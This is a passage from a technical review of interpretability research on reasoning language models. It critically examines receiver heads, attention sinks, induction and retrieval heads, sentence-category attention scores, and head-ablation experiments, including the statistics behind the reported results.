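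The baseline model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 56 heads in its circuit for problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The number of emergent heads depended on the training:

- Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, added 32 heads, mostly in early and middle layers.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written reasoning traces, added 34, mostly in middle and late layers.
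- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, added 19 or 20 depending on the training problems. During GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning were spread over early and middle layers, so this method also gives no consistent location for reasoning heads.

To see whether the emergent heads mattered, Park and colleagues ablated roughly five to ten of them by setting their output to zero. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this lowered scores on all four tests, for example from 66.2 to 59.0 on the AMC and from 30.0 to 26.6 on AIME 2024, a harder competition. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so that drop amounts to a single problem. Ablating heads from the baseline circuit lowered the AMC score further, to 53.0. In the 7B model, ablating the emergent heads raised three of the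 four scores, including AIME 2024 from 40.0 to 53.3. The paper's statement that this ablation "consistently degrades performance" therefore fits only the smaller model.

Another result raises doubts about calling these heads "emergent". When Park and colleagues ablated the heads from supervised fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the MATH score fell from 56.0 to 0.10 and the AMC score from 38.5 to 0.05. The scores without ablation are those of the original model, before fine-tuning. The heads therefore appear to have been indispensable already, and training appears only to have brought them above the threshold for the circuit. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights of existing heads and doesn't add new ones.

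Users can turn Qwen3-8B's reasoning trace on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. Park and colleagues found many heads that were in the circuit only with thinking off, but none that were in it only with thinking on. They therefore ablated a group of the thinking-off heads, or halved their output, while thinking was off. Their tests included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

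| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, heads ablated | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, head output halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

Ablation improved four of the five scores, but the gains on the two AIME tests amount to two problems each, and the AMC score fell by 6 points. The improvement shrank when the model had more attempts at each problem. With up to 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the intact model was slightly more likely to get at least one correct answer. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model explore different solutions over many attempts.

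The absence of heads exclusive to thinking mode suggests that Qwen3-8B writes its reasoning traces with heads it also uses for other answers, and receiver heads could be among them. But this study's prompts are poorly suited to finding receiver heads because they contain only the start of an answer, where a head that retrieves information from 50 sentences back has nothing to retrieve. To show whether receiver heads emerge during training, researchers would have to measure kurtosis on long traces at successive stages. Park and colleagues saved their models every 100 training steps, and the same design would work for kurtosis if each saved model processed the same long traces.

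*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the method to another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It uses kurtosis to find receiver heads, uses those heads to score sentences in the model's traces, and treats the highest-scoring sentences as thought anchors. This shows that the procedure is easy to reuse, but the paper does not test whether the heads are distinct.

### Attention sinks

Researchers might already know receiver heads by another name. Attention sinks, induction heads and retrieval heads can all produce a vertical stripe in a sentence attention matrix. *Thought Anchors* does not report comparing its receiver heads with any of these.

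Attention sinks are positions, often the first in the context, that many heads attend to by default. In Schallon's study, 31 to 44 per cent of heads in four BLOOM models gave most of their attention to the first token. These models encode position with ALiBi, which makes it harder for some heads to attend to distant text, so the percentages may not apply to Qwen or Llama models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the first token is in the prompt, before the trace, so a sink there would take attention away from the trace without creating a stripe in it.

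An attention sink inside the trace would be a bigger problem. If a head gave a large weight to one full stop or line break throughout the later text, the sentence containing it would have a dark stripe whatever the sentence means.

Schallon tests for sinks by measuring each head's average attention to the first token and the entropy of its attention. The first measure could be extended to punctuation in a trace, to see how much of a sentence's score comes from a single mark. Another check is to weight attention by the length of each token's value vector, which carries what the head reads from that token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, multiplying each attention weight by that length and rescaling the results to add up to one. If a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to a full stop with a value vector of length 0.1, and 40 per cent to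 a number with a value vector of length 2, the weighted shares are 7 per cent for the full stop and 93 per cent for the number. A stripe that disappears under this weighting is probably a sink, since the head was taking little information from it.

Moving a planning sentence elsewhere in the trace would also help test whether it draws attention because of its content. If it does, the attention stripe should move with it. If the stripe stays at the old position, which now holds a different sentence, that would suggest an attention sink.

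### Induction heads

An induction head continues an earlier pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends from the second "A" to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. Feucht and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a word made of several tokens and copy its meaning.

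When a long passage repeats, an induction head produces a diagonal line. In the base-16 trace, sentences 50 to 58 redo the calculations in sentences 23 to 32 in nearly the same order, so an induction head would attend to each earlier step as the model repeated it. A vertical stripe would form if the same item kept recurring. The number 419,430 first appears in sentence 32 and then in eight later sentences. If an induction head attended to its first appearance each time, sentence 32 would receive repeated attention because the model was copying a number.

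Researchers can identify induction heads with meaningless text. Feucht and colleagues repeat a random sequence of tokens and measure how much each head attends to the token it should copy next. They also run the model on a prompt with the repetition and on one without it, transfer one head's output from the first run to the second, and measure how much the probability of the correct token rises. In Llama-2-7b, the two measures correlated at .63 for token copying. The top token-copying heads were more likely to be in late layers, while the top concept-copying heads were mostly in early to middle layers.

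The same tests on the top heads by kurtosis would show how many of them are induction heads. They are especially relevant to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B because its receiver heads are in late layers, and many of its token induction heads would be too if it resembles the models that Feucht and colleagues studied. Another test, on the traces themselves, would separate later sentences that reuse wording from the broadcasting sentence from those that don't. An induction head should lose most of its stripe when only the sentences that don't reuse wording are counted.

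### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are probably the closest known relatives of receiver heads, because they fetch specific information from far back in the context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking a question that only this sentence could answer. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head's highest attention weight fell on that token in the hidden sentence as the model wrote it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copied, averaged over about 600 tests per model.

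Only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1, the cutoff Wu and colleagues chose. The same heads performed retrieval before and after further training, and retrieval scores in a base model and its later version correlated at between .84 and .91 in three model families. If receiver heads were mostly retrieval heads, most of them should already exist in the base model. Bogdan and colleagues' Llama comparison fits that expectation better than their Qwen comparison does.

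Retrieval heads also matter for chains of thought. When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on GSM8K word problems with written reasoning fell from 45.1 to 22.1 per cent. Disabling 50 random heads reduced it to 34.4 per cent. Without written reasoning, accuracy was below 3 per cent in every condition, which left little room for a drop. In the failures they examined, the model often lost details of the question, such as the price of a pair of shoes, and made up others.

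A retrieval head would produce a vertical stripe at any sentence whose contents the model uses many times, such as a formula or an intermediate result. The hidden-sentence test could identify such heads among the top heads by kurtosis. If 5 per cent of all heads are retrieval heads, about three of the 64 receiver heads would be retrieval heads by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that the two methods find largely the same heads. Within a trace, one could test for a retrieval head by checking whether it attends to the exact word that the model is writing. A receiver head that kept attending to "Let me check that." while the model did arithmetic would fail this test, because the model would not be copying those words.

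Long-range attention to a trace does not always form a stripe. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) selects the heads in three distilled R1 models that give the most attention to the reasoning trace while the model writes its final answer. In the paper's examples, the attention moves forward through the trace as the answer progresses, which produces a sloping line. Such a head spreads its attention over many sentences, so it could have low kurtosis despite relying heavily on the trace. The paper also warns that some early-layer heads may rank highly only because the trace is longer than the other parts of the text.

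A single head can also behave in more than one of these ways. Feucht and colleagues found heads that attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word. Wu and colleagues saw the retrieval heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct attend mainly to the first tokens of the input, as sink heads do, when the model failed to find the hidden sentence and invented an answer. A head's kurtosis, averaged over a whole trace, could mix periods of retrieval with periods when there was nothing to retrieve. Classifying each instance of attention separately would avoid forcing such a head into one category.

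## Which sentences receive the most attention?

Bogdan and colleagues found that plans, doubts and checks received the most attention through receiver heads, while calculations received little. This may be because later text draws mostly on the sentences that organise the reasoning. But kinds of sentence also differ in length and position, which can affect a sentence's score regardless of its function.

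### Eight categories of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues adapted an earlier classification of reasoning steps and sorted sentences into eight categories. Four of them matter most for the comparison, and the base-16 trace has examples of each:

- Plan generation states or chooses a next step: "Let's try that approach to cross-verify."
- Uncertainty management expresses doubt or goes back on something: "Wait, is that always the case?"
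- Self-checking verifies earlier work: "Wait, let me check my calculations again."
- Active computation does algebra or arithmetic: "So, 6×65536=393216".

The other categories are problem setup, fact retrieval, result consolidation (gathering or restating intermediate results) and final answer emission. Active computation is the largest category, with 32.7 per cent of sentences, followed by fact retrieval (20.1 per cent), plan generation (15.5 per cent) and uncertainty management (14.0 per cent). Problem setup and final answer emission together make up about 3 per cent, leaving less than 15 per cent for result consolidation and self-checking combined.

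OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels, and some of its distinctions are subtle. In the base-16 trace, it labelled "Let me check that." as uncertainty management, although a very similar sentence in the list above is labelled as self-checking. It labelled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." as a plan, though the sentence reads more like an explanation. If GPT-4o confused plans, doubts and checks with one another, the order of those three categories could change, but the contrast between them and computation would change little.

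GPT-4o's labelling of checks affects that contrast more. The model announces a check in sentence 46 and redoes the arithmetic in sentences 50 to 58, but GPT-4o labelled those nine sentences as active computation. Sentence 46 is the only one of the 74 sentences labelled as self-checking, so the category's average for this trace comes from the announcement of the check and excludes the arithmetic that carries it out.

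GPT-4o had access to the whole trace when it labelled each sentence, including the text that came later. It may have been more likely to label a sentence as planning if later sentences carried out the plan. Plans that are carried out probably also receive the most attention from later text, so this labelling method could exaggerate the link between planning and attention. Labelling each sentence using only that sentence and the text before it would remove this problem.

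Some evidence suggests that the categories reflect differences inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations in the last layer of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaged over each sentence. On traces outside its training data, it recognised 79 per cent of uncertainty management sentences and 74 per cent of computations. The differences it used may be superficial, however, since many uncertainty management sentences can be identified by the word "Wait" and many computations by their digits.

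### Scores by category

For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the comparison used the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis and plotted how each category's receiver-head score varied across traces. Plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking consistently scored highest. Active computation received very little attention, although it accounts for almost a third of the sentences. The paper reports no significance test of these differences for this model.

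Plans can have a high average without making up most of the broadcasting sentences. Suppose that 10 per cent of plans and 5 per cent of computations are broadcasting sentences. Computations are twice as common as plans, so 1,000 sentences with the proportions above would include about 16 broadcasting sentences of each type.

Sentence length may explain part of the gap, because averaging over tokens can favour short sentences. Qwen models treat every digit as a separate token, so computations can contain more tokens than they appear to. The sum "393216+24576=417,792" has about 20 tokens, and "Let me check that." has about five. If only one token in each received attention, and the amounts were equal, the shorter sentence would score about four times as high. The real effect is probably weaker, since tokens in the same sentence tend to attract similar amounts of attention.

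### The same comparison in a Llama model

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same three categories scored highest. The differences looked smaller in the plots, so Bogdan and colleagues compared each of the three with fact retrieval and with active computation, using paired t-tests, which compare categories within the same trace. All six tests had p-values of .01 or less.

Tokenisation might explain part of the smaller gap between plans and computations. Llama 3 models put up to three digits in one token, so the sum above takes about nine tokens instead of 20, and averaging over tokens lowers its score less. If so, the two models should have more similar gaps when attention is totalled instead of averaged.

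The tests on Llama used the top 64 heads because the contrast was clearer than with 16. When researchers make such a choice after seeing the results, the p-values overstate the evidence. If they try two numbers of heads and keep the one with the lower p-value, a p-value of .01 or less can occur by chance up to 2 per cent of the time, or up to 3 per cent if they try three. This weakens the finding only modestly, since the same categories ranked highest with 16 heads.

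The choice of how many heads to use has more effect on the apparent size of the differences. Some of the larger differences with 64 heads may be due to noise that happened to increase them, and choosing the number that gives the clearest result keeps that noise. Researchers could instead choose the number of heads using half of the problems and measure the differences on the other half, or plot the differences for every number of heads.

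The p-values may also be too low because the 20 traces are solutions to only 10 problems, one correct and one incorrect for each, and two solutions to the same problem may resemble each other. In the worst case, where both solutions always showed the same difference between categories, a p-value of .01 from 20 traces would be about .08 from 10 problems. Averaging the two traces for each problem before testing would avoid this.

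The Llama result shows that the pattern is not limited to one model, but the two models are closely related. DeepSeek trained both on traces written by its larger R1 model, and Bogdan and colleagues gave them the same 10 problems. The pattern may not hold in other subjects. A five-day project on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, used resampling and found that influential sentences centred on fact retrieval rather than planning. That result does not show where receiver heads attend, but it is a reason to repeat the attention comparison on legal traces.

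### The effect of position

Position could also make one category look more important than another. Later sentences share attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers their scores (dilution), but they are also closer to the text that follows them, which raises their scores (proximity).

Two imaginary heads illustrate the effects in a trace of 100 sentences of equal length. One head always divides its attention evenly among all earlier sentences, so sentence $t$ gives each of them a share of $1/(t-1)$. Counting only sentences at least four places later, the average share that sentence 20 receives is

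$$\frac{1}{77}\sum_{t=24}^{100}\frac{1}{t-1}\approx 0.019$$

The other head divides its attention evenly among the 20 most recent sentences, so each gets a share of 0.05. Sentence 20 receives that share from only 17 of the 77 later sentences that count for it, while sentence 80 receives it from all 17 that count for it.

| Head | Sentence 20 | Sentence 80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attends evenly to all earlier sentences | 0.019 | 0.011 |
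| Attends evenly to the last 20 sentences | 0.011 | 0.050 |

The early sentence scores about 1.75 times as high as the late one in the first head, and the late sentence scores about 4.5 times as high as the early one in the second, even though neither head responds to the content of the sentences.

Attention heads also favour certain positions. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, found that heads in GPT-2 models favour both early and recent items, much as people do when they recall a list. MIT News describes research that attributes part of the preference for early text to causal masking, the rule that a token can't attend to later ones. Masking can favour the beginning of a text even when it matters little, and this bias grows with the number of layers. Positional encodings that link words more strongly to their neighbours counteract the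 bias.

Dilution may not increase steadily as a trace gets longer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) measures attention entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention widely, and reports relatively high values at the beginning of a response. This makes it hard to predict whether dilution or proximity will have the larger effect in a given head.

Position affects the comparison of categories only if they occur in different parts of a trace. Self-checking sentences tend to come in the second half, so proximity could raise their scores whatever their function. Position seems to matter less for the contrast between plans and computations. In the base-16 trace, which has 74 sentences, the average position is about 34 for plans, 37 for computations and 39 for doubts, so position could explain little of a difference between these categories. The other 19 traces may differ.

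Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position had invalidated their results, but they don't describe their checks. They considered correcting for position by reweighting the attention matrices but decided against it.

Correcting for only one of the effects could make the bias worse. One way to correct for proximity is to score every sentence over the same range, such as the attention it receives from sentences four to 20 places later. Sentences 20 and 80 would then score equally in the second imaginary head. In the first, sentence 20 would score 0.033 and sentence 80 would score 0.011, so the ratio between them would rise from 1.75 to three.

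Comparing sentences at matched positions would control for both effects, whichever is stronger. In the base-16 trace, sentence 49 is a plan ("Let me convert it step by step again.") and sentence 50 is the first calculation of the recheck. Nearly the same number of sentences come before each, and almost exactly the same text follows. A researcher could pair each plan with a computation a few places away in the same trace, take the difference between their scores, and average the differences for each problem. If plans still scored higher across problems, position could not be the reason. Pairing sentences with similar token counts would also control for length.

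Another way to control for position is to divide each trace into blocks of about ten sentences and shuffle the category labels within each block many times. Shuffling keeps each category at roughly the same positions but breaks its connection with particular sentences. If the real attention gap between plans and computations is larger than almost all the shuffled gaps, position alone is unlikely to explain it. This test uses every sentence, including those in the middle of long calculations with no plan nearby.

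### Which tokens within a sentence?

Sentence scores don't show which tokens in a sentence receive the attention, and this affects what a high score means. A token's vector can contain information only from that token and the text before it. A head that attends to "Wait" at the start of a sentence can therefore pick up a sign of hesitation, but nothing from the rest of the sentence. The full stop comes after all the words, so its vector could contain a summary of the sentence, but the full stop could also be an attention sink that contributes little.

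Bogdan and colleagues do not report how receiver heads divide their attention between opening words, numbers and punctuation. The closest measurements come from *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, which scores individual tokens in solutions to GSM8K problems by Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without reasoning training. It selects the heads that look back furthest on average, for example the top 30 per cent, and averages their attention weights to get $\bar A_{ts}$, the attention from token $t$ to token $s$. The score is

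$$\text{FAI}_s=\frac{1}{|T(s)|}\sum_{t\in T(s)}\bar A_{ts}$$

where $T(s)$ contains the response tokens between a minimum and a maximum distance after $s$. The highest scores mostly belong to definitions, intermediate results and points where the solution takes a decision.

The high scores for intermediate results could be consistent with the low scores that *Thought Anchors* reports for computations. A result may be one number in a long line of arithmetic, so averaging over the line hides the attention that number receives. Models also restate their results. In the base-16 trace, sentence 33 repeats the total from sentence 32, and GPT-4o labelled sentence 33 as result consolidation, so any attention to the restated number counts towards that category. The two studies also used different models and selected their heads differently.

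*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* finds that high-scoring tokens become more frequent towards the final answer, and attributes this to the need to consolidate earlier reasoning. Proximity to the tokens that attend to them may also raise their scores. Scores only count attention from later tokens within a maximum distance, which makes them comparable through most of the response. But tokens near the end have less text after them than that distance, so their scores come only from nearby tokens.

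The first word of a trace may attract attention regardless of what its sentence says. Many reasoning models begin their traces with "Okay" or "Alright", and *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that attention in reasoning mode is largely anchored to "Okay". The base-16 trace also begins this way, in a sentence that restates the problem. A high score for such a sentence could reflect learned attention to the opening word, so it would be weak evidence that the model was using the restatement. Repeating the comparison without the first sentence of each trace would show whether those sentences affect the result.

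The available measurements for words such as "Wait" cover the attention they give, not the attention they receive. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* finds that "Wait", "Maybe", "First" and "Then" often concentrate their attention on a few positions, while many formula fragments spread theirs widely. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* finds that attention reaches further back at the start of a new phrase and then becomes local again. Later text may attend to the phrase's first token or to one that follows it. These results suggest that the opening words of later sentences could produce much of a broadcasting sentence's stripe. Researchers could test this by recalculating the vertical attention scores using only the first few tokens of each later sentence.

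## What happens when receiver heads are ablated?

Receiver heads attend to plans, doubts and checks. To test whether this attention helps a model reach its answer or is only a by-product, Bogdan and colleagues disabled the heads with the highest kurtosis and counted how often R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still solved mathematics problems. Accuracy fell further than when they disabled other heads in the same layers, but the difference was significant only when they disabled more than a quarter of the model's heads.

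### The main experiment

The test used 32 problems from the MATH dataset that the intact model solves between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, which leaves room for accuracy to fall. The model made 16 attempts at each problem in each condition, so every accuracy figure rests on 512 responses. Bogdan and colleagues cut off each response at 16,384 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had not reached an answer by then. (They also write this limit as $2^{16}$, but $2^{16}$ is 65,536 and 16,384 is $2^{14}$.)

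They ranked all 1,920 heads by average kurtosis and ablated the top 128, 256 or 512 (about 7, 13 or 27 per cent). For each set, they built a control set with the same number of heads in each layer, chosen at random from the remaining heads. Without this matching, a difference in accuracy might only reflect the fact that many receiver heads are in this model's later layers.

The June 2025 version of the paper gives these results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

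| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64.1% (56.0–72.1) | 64.1% (56.0–72.1) | – |
| 128 | no significant change | no significant change | – |
| 256 | 48.8% (39.3–58.3) | 52.7% (43.0–62.5) | 3.9 points |
| 512 | 27.7% (17.2–38.2) | 37.3% (27.5–47.1) | 9.6 points |

The two intervals at 512 heads overlap, but the difference is significant in a paired t-test (t[31] = 2.55, p = .02). Much of the intervals' width comes from some problems being harder than others, and this variation largely cancels out when the paired test compares the two conditions on each problem. The t value implies that the 9.6-point gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 17 points, so the true effect could be small or quite large.

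Bogdan and colleagues report this test only for the largest of their three sets. Correcting for tests of all three would raise the p-value to about .05, the usual significance threshold.

Ablation might also lower accuracy by making the model generate text until it reaches the token limit. But leaving out unfinished responses hardly changed the result. Accuracy was 29 per cent after ablating receiver heads and 39 per cent after ablating control heads (t[31] = 2.66, p = .02). If unfinished responses were spread evenly over the problems, these small changes imply that only about 3 to 6 per cent of responses were unfinished in either condition, so most failures were wrong answers.

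The paper does not report how many random control sets the researchers drew. If they drew only one, it could by chance contain unusually unimportant heads. The t-test would not detect this because it accounts for variation between problems, not between control sets. Chance matters less with 512 heads than it would with 16, but repeating the experiment with several control sets would show how much accuracy varies between them.

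### How much of the loss is specific to receiver heads?

Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered the model's accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. Ablating 512 control heads, which were other heads from the same layers, lowered it by 26.8 points, so about three quarters of the loss would have occurred without targeting receiver heads. The proportion is almost the same at 256 heads, where the losses were 15.3 and 11.4 points.

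This comparison may understate the importance of attention to broadcasting sentences. Even randomly selected heads tend to focus on the same sentences, so the control heads probably draw on some of the same sentences as the receiver heads. Ablating the control heads may therefore remove some of the same information.

However, the extra 9.6 points may have nothing to do with broadcasting sentences. The controls match the receiver heads by layer but not by the size of the vectors they write to the residual stream. If high-kurtosis heads tend to write larger vectors, removing them would disturb later layers more, regardless of which sentences they attend to. The experiment also has no comparison task that requires little reasoning, so it is unclear whether the receiver heads matter especially for reasoning or for producing coherent text in general.

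The results for smaller sets count against the idea that a few highly concentrated heads are essential. Bogdan and colleagues score sentences using heads that are all in the top 128, yet ablating those 128 made no significant difference to accuracy. More than half of the final gap appeared when they also ablated the heads ranked 257 to 512, which have lower kurtosis. If the top heads did something the rest of the model couldn't, most of the gap should have appeared earlier.

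The lower-ranked heads may function similarly to the top ones, so that the model fails only when most of them are removed. Alternatively, kurtosis may correlate with some other property that makes a head useful. Ablating the heads ranked 1 to 256 in one run and those ranked 257 to 512 in another would help separate these explanations. If ablating the second group did as much damage as ablating the first, extreme concentration would not be what makes a head important.

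### The altered control in late layers

When Bogdan and colleagues ablated 512 receiver heads, some late layers had too few other heads to form a control set of the same size, because more than half of the 40 heads in each of these layers were in the top 512. In those layers, they used the heads with the lowest kurtosis as the control set. For example, if 24 of a layer's heads were receiver heads, the control set would contain the 16 other heads and the eight receiver heads with the lowest kurtosis.

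Those eight heads make up a fifth of the layer but a third of its control set. They are ablated in both conditions, so they cannot contribute to the difference between the two, which probably makes the gap smaller than it would be with no overlap.

The change also means that the control is no longer random in these layers. In the example, the receiver-head condition leaves only the 16 heads with the lowest kurtosis working, and the control condition leaves only the 16 with the highest. This comparison is reasonable, but it differs from testing whether receiver heads matter more than typical heads, because heads with very low kurtosis may be unusual too. For example, a head that attends only to the last few tokens would have low vertical attention scores for every sentence, and losing it might harm the model more or less than losing an average head.

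The 256-head comparison is cleaner because it did not require this change, but its gap is only 3.9 points. The simplest way to make it informative would be to test more problems. If the standard error at 256 heads were also about 3.8 points, it would take roughly four times as many problems for a 3.9-point gap to be significant.

### Setting heads to zero or to their mean

Researchers can disable a head in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Zero ablation replaces the head's output to the residual stream with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a sample of other text. Bogdan and colleagues do not say which method they used.

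If $o_i$ is what a head writes at position $i$ and $\bar o$ is its average, then

$$o_i=\bar o+(o_i-\bar o)$$

A head's output is the sum of its average across inputs and a deviation from that average, which carries the information about the current text. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Suppose a head's output in some direction is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Mean ablation changes that output by at most 1, but zero ablation changes it by at least 4. Later layers were trained with a value near 5, so zeroing the head can disrupt them even if the variation between 4 and 6 was useless.

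Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that an ablation should measure the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. They call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the input. Zero and mean ablation are both total, but they can still underestimate this performance, because a poorly chosen replacement value does damage of its own and makes the component look more important than it is.

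With 512 heads disabled at once, this added damage could be large. If the researchers used zero ablation, part of the 26.8 points the model lost in the control condition could come from removing the constant terms rather than any information about the problem. Mean ablation might raise both accuracy figures and change the share of the loss that is specific to receiver heads.

The gap between the two conditions could also depend on the ablation method. A head that ranks highly by kurtosis may still give most of its attention to one token in the prompt. Such a head writes nearly the same vector at every position, unless the token's value vector is close to zero. Zero ablation removes this constant output, while mean ablation mostly preserves it. If many of the top-ranked heads are like this, zeroing them could do more damage than zeroing the control heads, for reasons unrelated to broadcasting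 sentences.

The effect of mean-ablating a receiver head depends on which traces are used to compute the mean. If the head attends to one broadcasting sentence throughout the later text, its output there is roughly constant within that trace. A mean over the same trace would therefore preserve much of the information from the broadcasting sentence. A mean over traces on other problems would remove that information, which makes it the better choice for disabling the head.

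### A follow-up on one problem

A sentence's counterfactual importance is how much the final answers change when a resampled sentence with a different meaning replaces it. An informal follow-up measured this before and after ablation, using one problem, 12 rollouts, and the same distilled Qwen and Llama models as *Thought Anchors*. Ablating the receiver heads roughly doubled the importance of plans and reduced that of computations. Random ablation also raised the importance of plans, while that of the other categories fell to about zero. In Qwen3-14B, ablating receiver heads had no significant effect.

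These results establish very little. With 12 rollouts, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, compared with about 10 points for the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues used. The calculation also uses only replacements that differ enough in meaning from the original sentence, on average about half of them. That leaves around six, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than ten. Plans gained importance after both kinds of ablation, so the increase isn't specific to receiver heads. A single problem also can't show how much the effect varies between problems, so the absence of an effect in Qwen3-14B is no better evidence than the changes in the other models.

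### Heads chosen by their effect or output

Bogdan and colleagues chose heads by how they distribute attention, without checking whether the model's output depended on them. Other researchers have chosen heads by their effect on the output and found much smaller sets whose removal is far more damaging.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, gave four models symbolic logic problems with worked examples. At each step, the model had to select a proven fact and a rule to apply to it. To find the heads responsible, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant fact, rule or demonstration, so that the correct next token differed too. They then ran the model on the altered prompt $\tilde p$, inserted one head's activation from the original prompt $p$, and measured how much this raised the probability of the original token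 $t$:

$$\text{AIE}_h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(P(t_i\mid\tilde p_i,\;a_h\leftarrow a_h(p_i))-P(t_i\mid\tilde p_i)\Big)$$

This average indirect effect is high when the head alone carries enough information to restore the original choice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single head had an effect of more than 30 percentage points on the choice of rule.

When Nguyen and colleagues used this score to choose about 3 per cent of heads and set them to zero, the models' accuracy on individual inference steps fell to nearly zero. Ablating the same share of random heads, averaged over three draws, reduced accuracy much less. On ProntoQA, a test with true-or-false answers, the Phi-4 model scored 44.6 per cent after the targeted ablation, which is about chance level. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 3 per cent would be 58 heads, fewer than half the number of receiver heads that Bogdan and colleagues removed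 without a significant effect.

Removing all the selected heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, not only on logic but also on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models use these heads for broad knowledge tasks too. A similar comparison would be useful for receiver heads.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model without special training for reasoning. They prompted it to answer 32 simple arithmetic word problems, with and without written steps. For every token of the written reasoning and every head, they copied the head's output into the run without reasoning, just after "The answer is", and measured how far the predictions moved towards those of the run with reasoning. No single head moved them much, so they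 grouped the tokens by part of speech, took the three best heads for each group and combined them.

Setting receiver heads to zero while the model wrote its reasoning reduced the number of correct answers from 21 (65.6 per cent) to none, while zeroing random heads reduced it to 12 (37.5 per cent). Another control ranked heads by how strongly the model's predictions changed when random noise replaced their output, and zeroing the highest-ranked heads left four correct answers. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that strongly affect the output in general, whether or not they carry reasoning.

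Removing the selected heads also reduced accuracy on plain arithmetic, from 34.4 to 9.4 per cent when the model only had to complete an equation. Removing random heads made no difference. Dura and colleagues describe failures in which the model lost the phrase introducing the answer, mixed in details from the worked example or corrupted numbers. They do not regard the heads as a circuit for reasoning alone. Bogdan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so similar failures could explain some of the loss in their experiment.

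Heads that attend to the right text may do nothing useful with it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score a head by what it writes. They hide a sentence in a long text and ask a question that the model can answer only by understanding the sentence, because copying matching words is not enough. The contribution of token $j$ through one head to the correct answer token $y$ is

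$$\phi_{ij}=u_y^{T}\left(A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\right)$$

where $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to calculate the score of $y$ as the next token. The head's own score is the sum of these contributions over the hidden sentence, minus the average for a stretch of other text of the same length. In their illustration, one head gives 30 per cent of its attention to "Eiffel Tower" but does nothing to promote the correct answer, "Yuki". Another head gives the same words only 8 per cent and strongly promotes that answer.

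Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 0.401 to zero. Arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed close to normal. Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that pushed just as strongly towards the answer but drew their information from outside the hidden sentence. This hardly affected the answers, so removing heads that favour the right token does not by itself explain the large drop.

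They also scored heads with the same formula but with attention weights in place of $\phi$, which shows how much is lost by looking at attention alone. Ablating 50 heads chosen this way reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, a severe drop, though not to zero. In Qwen3-32B the attention version did far less damage than the full version (0.346 against 0.077), and in two other models the versions were about equal. In Gemma-3-27B the attention version did more damage (0.118 against 0.369 after ablating 20 heads). Attention can therefore be enough to find heads that matter, but how well it works varies a lot between models. Kurtosis is probably even less reliable, because it rewards concentration on any sentence, whereas this attention score uses a known hidden sentence.

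The following table compares these results with those of Wu and colleagues, who ablated retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The last column shows how much of the loss also occurred when control heads were ablated.

| Heads chosen by | Heads ablated | Intact model | Chosen heads ablated | Control heads ablated | Control loss as share of loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kurtosis (Bogdan and colleagues) | 512 | 64.1% | 27.7% | 37.3% | 74% |
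| Copying from a hidden sentence (Wu and colleagues) | 50 | 45.1% | 22.1% | 34.4% | 47% |
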